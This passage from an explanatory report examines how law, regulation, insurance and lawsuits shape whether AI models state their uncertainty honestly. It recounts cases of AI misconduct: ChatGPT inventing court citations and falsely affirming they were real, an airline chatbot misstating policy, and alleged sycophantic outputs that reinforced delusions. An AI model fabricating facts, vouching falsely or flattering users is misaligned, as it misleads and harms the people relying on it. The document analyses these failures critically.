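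These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses of stand-alone systems, and medical devices among the regulated products.

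National market surveillance authorities will enforce the duties. They received their powers on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report (2026), enforcement can't begin in practice until each country has set up its authority. Assistants that answer the public's questions about tax or medicine are usually outside the high-risk category, so any effect on them would have to come through models that developers also sell for high-risk uses.

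### Medical devices and bank models

Under American medical device law, when a product has one defined job, a regulator can require tests of how often it declines to give a result as well as how accurate it is. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. In the trial behind the decision, it detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The manufacturer also had to test how often the software could give a result, which it did for 96.1% of participants. It abstains, giving no diagnosis, when the photographs are too poor.

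But a patient can't tell from those figures alone how sure to be of a positive result. Where a quarter of the people tested have the disease, as was roughly true in the trial, about 75% of positive results are right. Where only 5% have it, about 33% are right, even though the software and its measured performance are the same. To judge how confident to be in a result, a doctor needs to know both the published accuracy and how common the disease is among her own patients.

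Much software for doctors is exempt from medical device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she needn't rely primarily on the software. The review condition encourages sellers to show their sources and reasoning, but it doesn't require them to mark doubtful recommendations.

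The FDA's September 2022 guidance gave developers a reason to avoid stating probabilities. The agency treated software that gave a patient's probability of having a specific disease as outside the exemption, so a developer that wanted to stay exempt was safer listing possible diagnoses than attaching "70%" to one of them. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed parts of this guidance, including its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation.

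General assistants mostly stay outside medical device rules because a product's device status depends on its maker's intended use. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement helps keep the product out of device regulation even if users ignore it, but it doesn't help them judge a particular answer.

US bank regulators came closer to requiring an honest account of uncertainty. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have independent staff challenge their models, compare predictions with outcomes and allow for a model's uncertainty when using its results. A bank might, for example, hold extra capital because a loss estimate was imprecise. The guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score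 much better than a chatbot's paragraph. Regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative AI. Both versions place the duty on the bank, and they affect a developer only if the bank demands better evidence before it buys.

### Who pays for a false answer

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and OpenAI paid nothing.

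A fine on a user affects the developer only if customers change what they buy. If a lawyer fined $5,000 cancels a $20-a-month subscription, the developer loses $240 over a year, less than 5% of the fine. Developers that specialise in legal work have more to lose, because one widely reported case can put off many firms. Errors are also easier to notice in court, because judges and opposing lawyers look up citations. But when judges sanction lawyers, they are enforcing the lawyer's duty to check, which is the same whether or not the assistant hedged.

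Fines don't seem to have deterred lawyers much either. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not working.

A company can be liable for mistakes its chatbot makes when answering customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a grieving customer read in the airline's chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He couldn't, as another page of the airline's website correctly explained. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another, and awarded him about C$812 including interest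 and fees.

The award is tiny, but the principle applies to any company with a customer-service chatbot. Such a company has reason to restrict its chatbot to approved answers or to send hard questions to staff. It would also have reason to buy a chatbot that gives calibrated answers if a tribunal treated "I'm not sure, please check the fare rules" more leniently than a wrong answer stated as fact, but this tribunal didn't have to decide that. The chatbot's supplier was not a party, so any cost to it would depend on its contract with the airline.

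Insurers can spread such costs or refuse them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A business whose policy includes one bears the excluded losses itself, which may make it demand more of its AI supplier. Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. In the company's example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A chatbot that had always sounded certain and been 85% accurate would not have triggered a payment on that basis. A policy tied to a fall in accuracy therefore doesn't encourage calibration, but insurers could do so by charging less for systems whose confident answers prove reliable.

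### The attorneys general's letter and the lawsuits after it

State attorneys general can act against developers directly. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies about harmful chatbot conversations. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) links the letter to cases of mental health struggles, self-harm and violence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* quotes the demand that companies "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs". The attorneys general sent the letter to 13 companies and asked them to commit to many safeguards by 16 January 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025).

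A letter of this kind carries no penalty, but legal action followed. In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Florida sued the same month. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own courts. This sequence doesn't prove that the letter led to the suits, since dozens of private cases were also under way.

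*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. These allegations are mainly about safety and sycophancy, though bad medical advice does more harm when it sounds certain. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan explains that the suits rest on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices and accuse OpenAI of marketing its products as safe. A company could address part of such a claim by changing its advertising without changing the assistant.

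The sums could be large enough to matter to a developer. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. So far, the product changes that OpenAI cites in its defence, such as parental controls and break reminders, don't affect how sure ChatGPT sounds.

### Whether liability produces blanket disclaimers

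Critics of liability object that it encourages sellers to put the same warning on everything. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) supports them. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist also hadn't believed the claim, and the court found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damages he could recover. The ruling came from a single trial court and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a developer's lawyer would sensibly conclude that a general notice is an easy form of protection.

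Warnings inside the answers have become rarer, however. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive models and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% for models from 2022 to under 1% for models from 2025. If fear of liability were the main influence on the wording of answers, that share should have held steady or risen. Developers may have removed the disclaimers because users found them annoying, and kept the notice under the chat box and the terms of service. Users seldom read these, but they may satisfy a court just as well.

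Neither trend gives developers a legal reason to hedge the answers that need it. If a blanket notice excuses every mistake, a confident error costs no more in court than a hedged one. The same is true if a company must pay for every mistake whatever it said. That rule rewards accuracy and abstention, but not saying "probably" when the answer is uncertain. Courts would increase L only if they reduced a seller's liability because of a warning on the specific answer that proved wrong, but not because of a notice shown under every answer. Sellers might then hedge everything, so a court would also have to check how often the assistant gave the same warning on correct answers.
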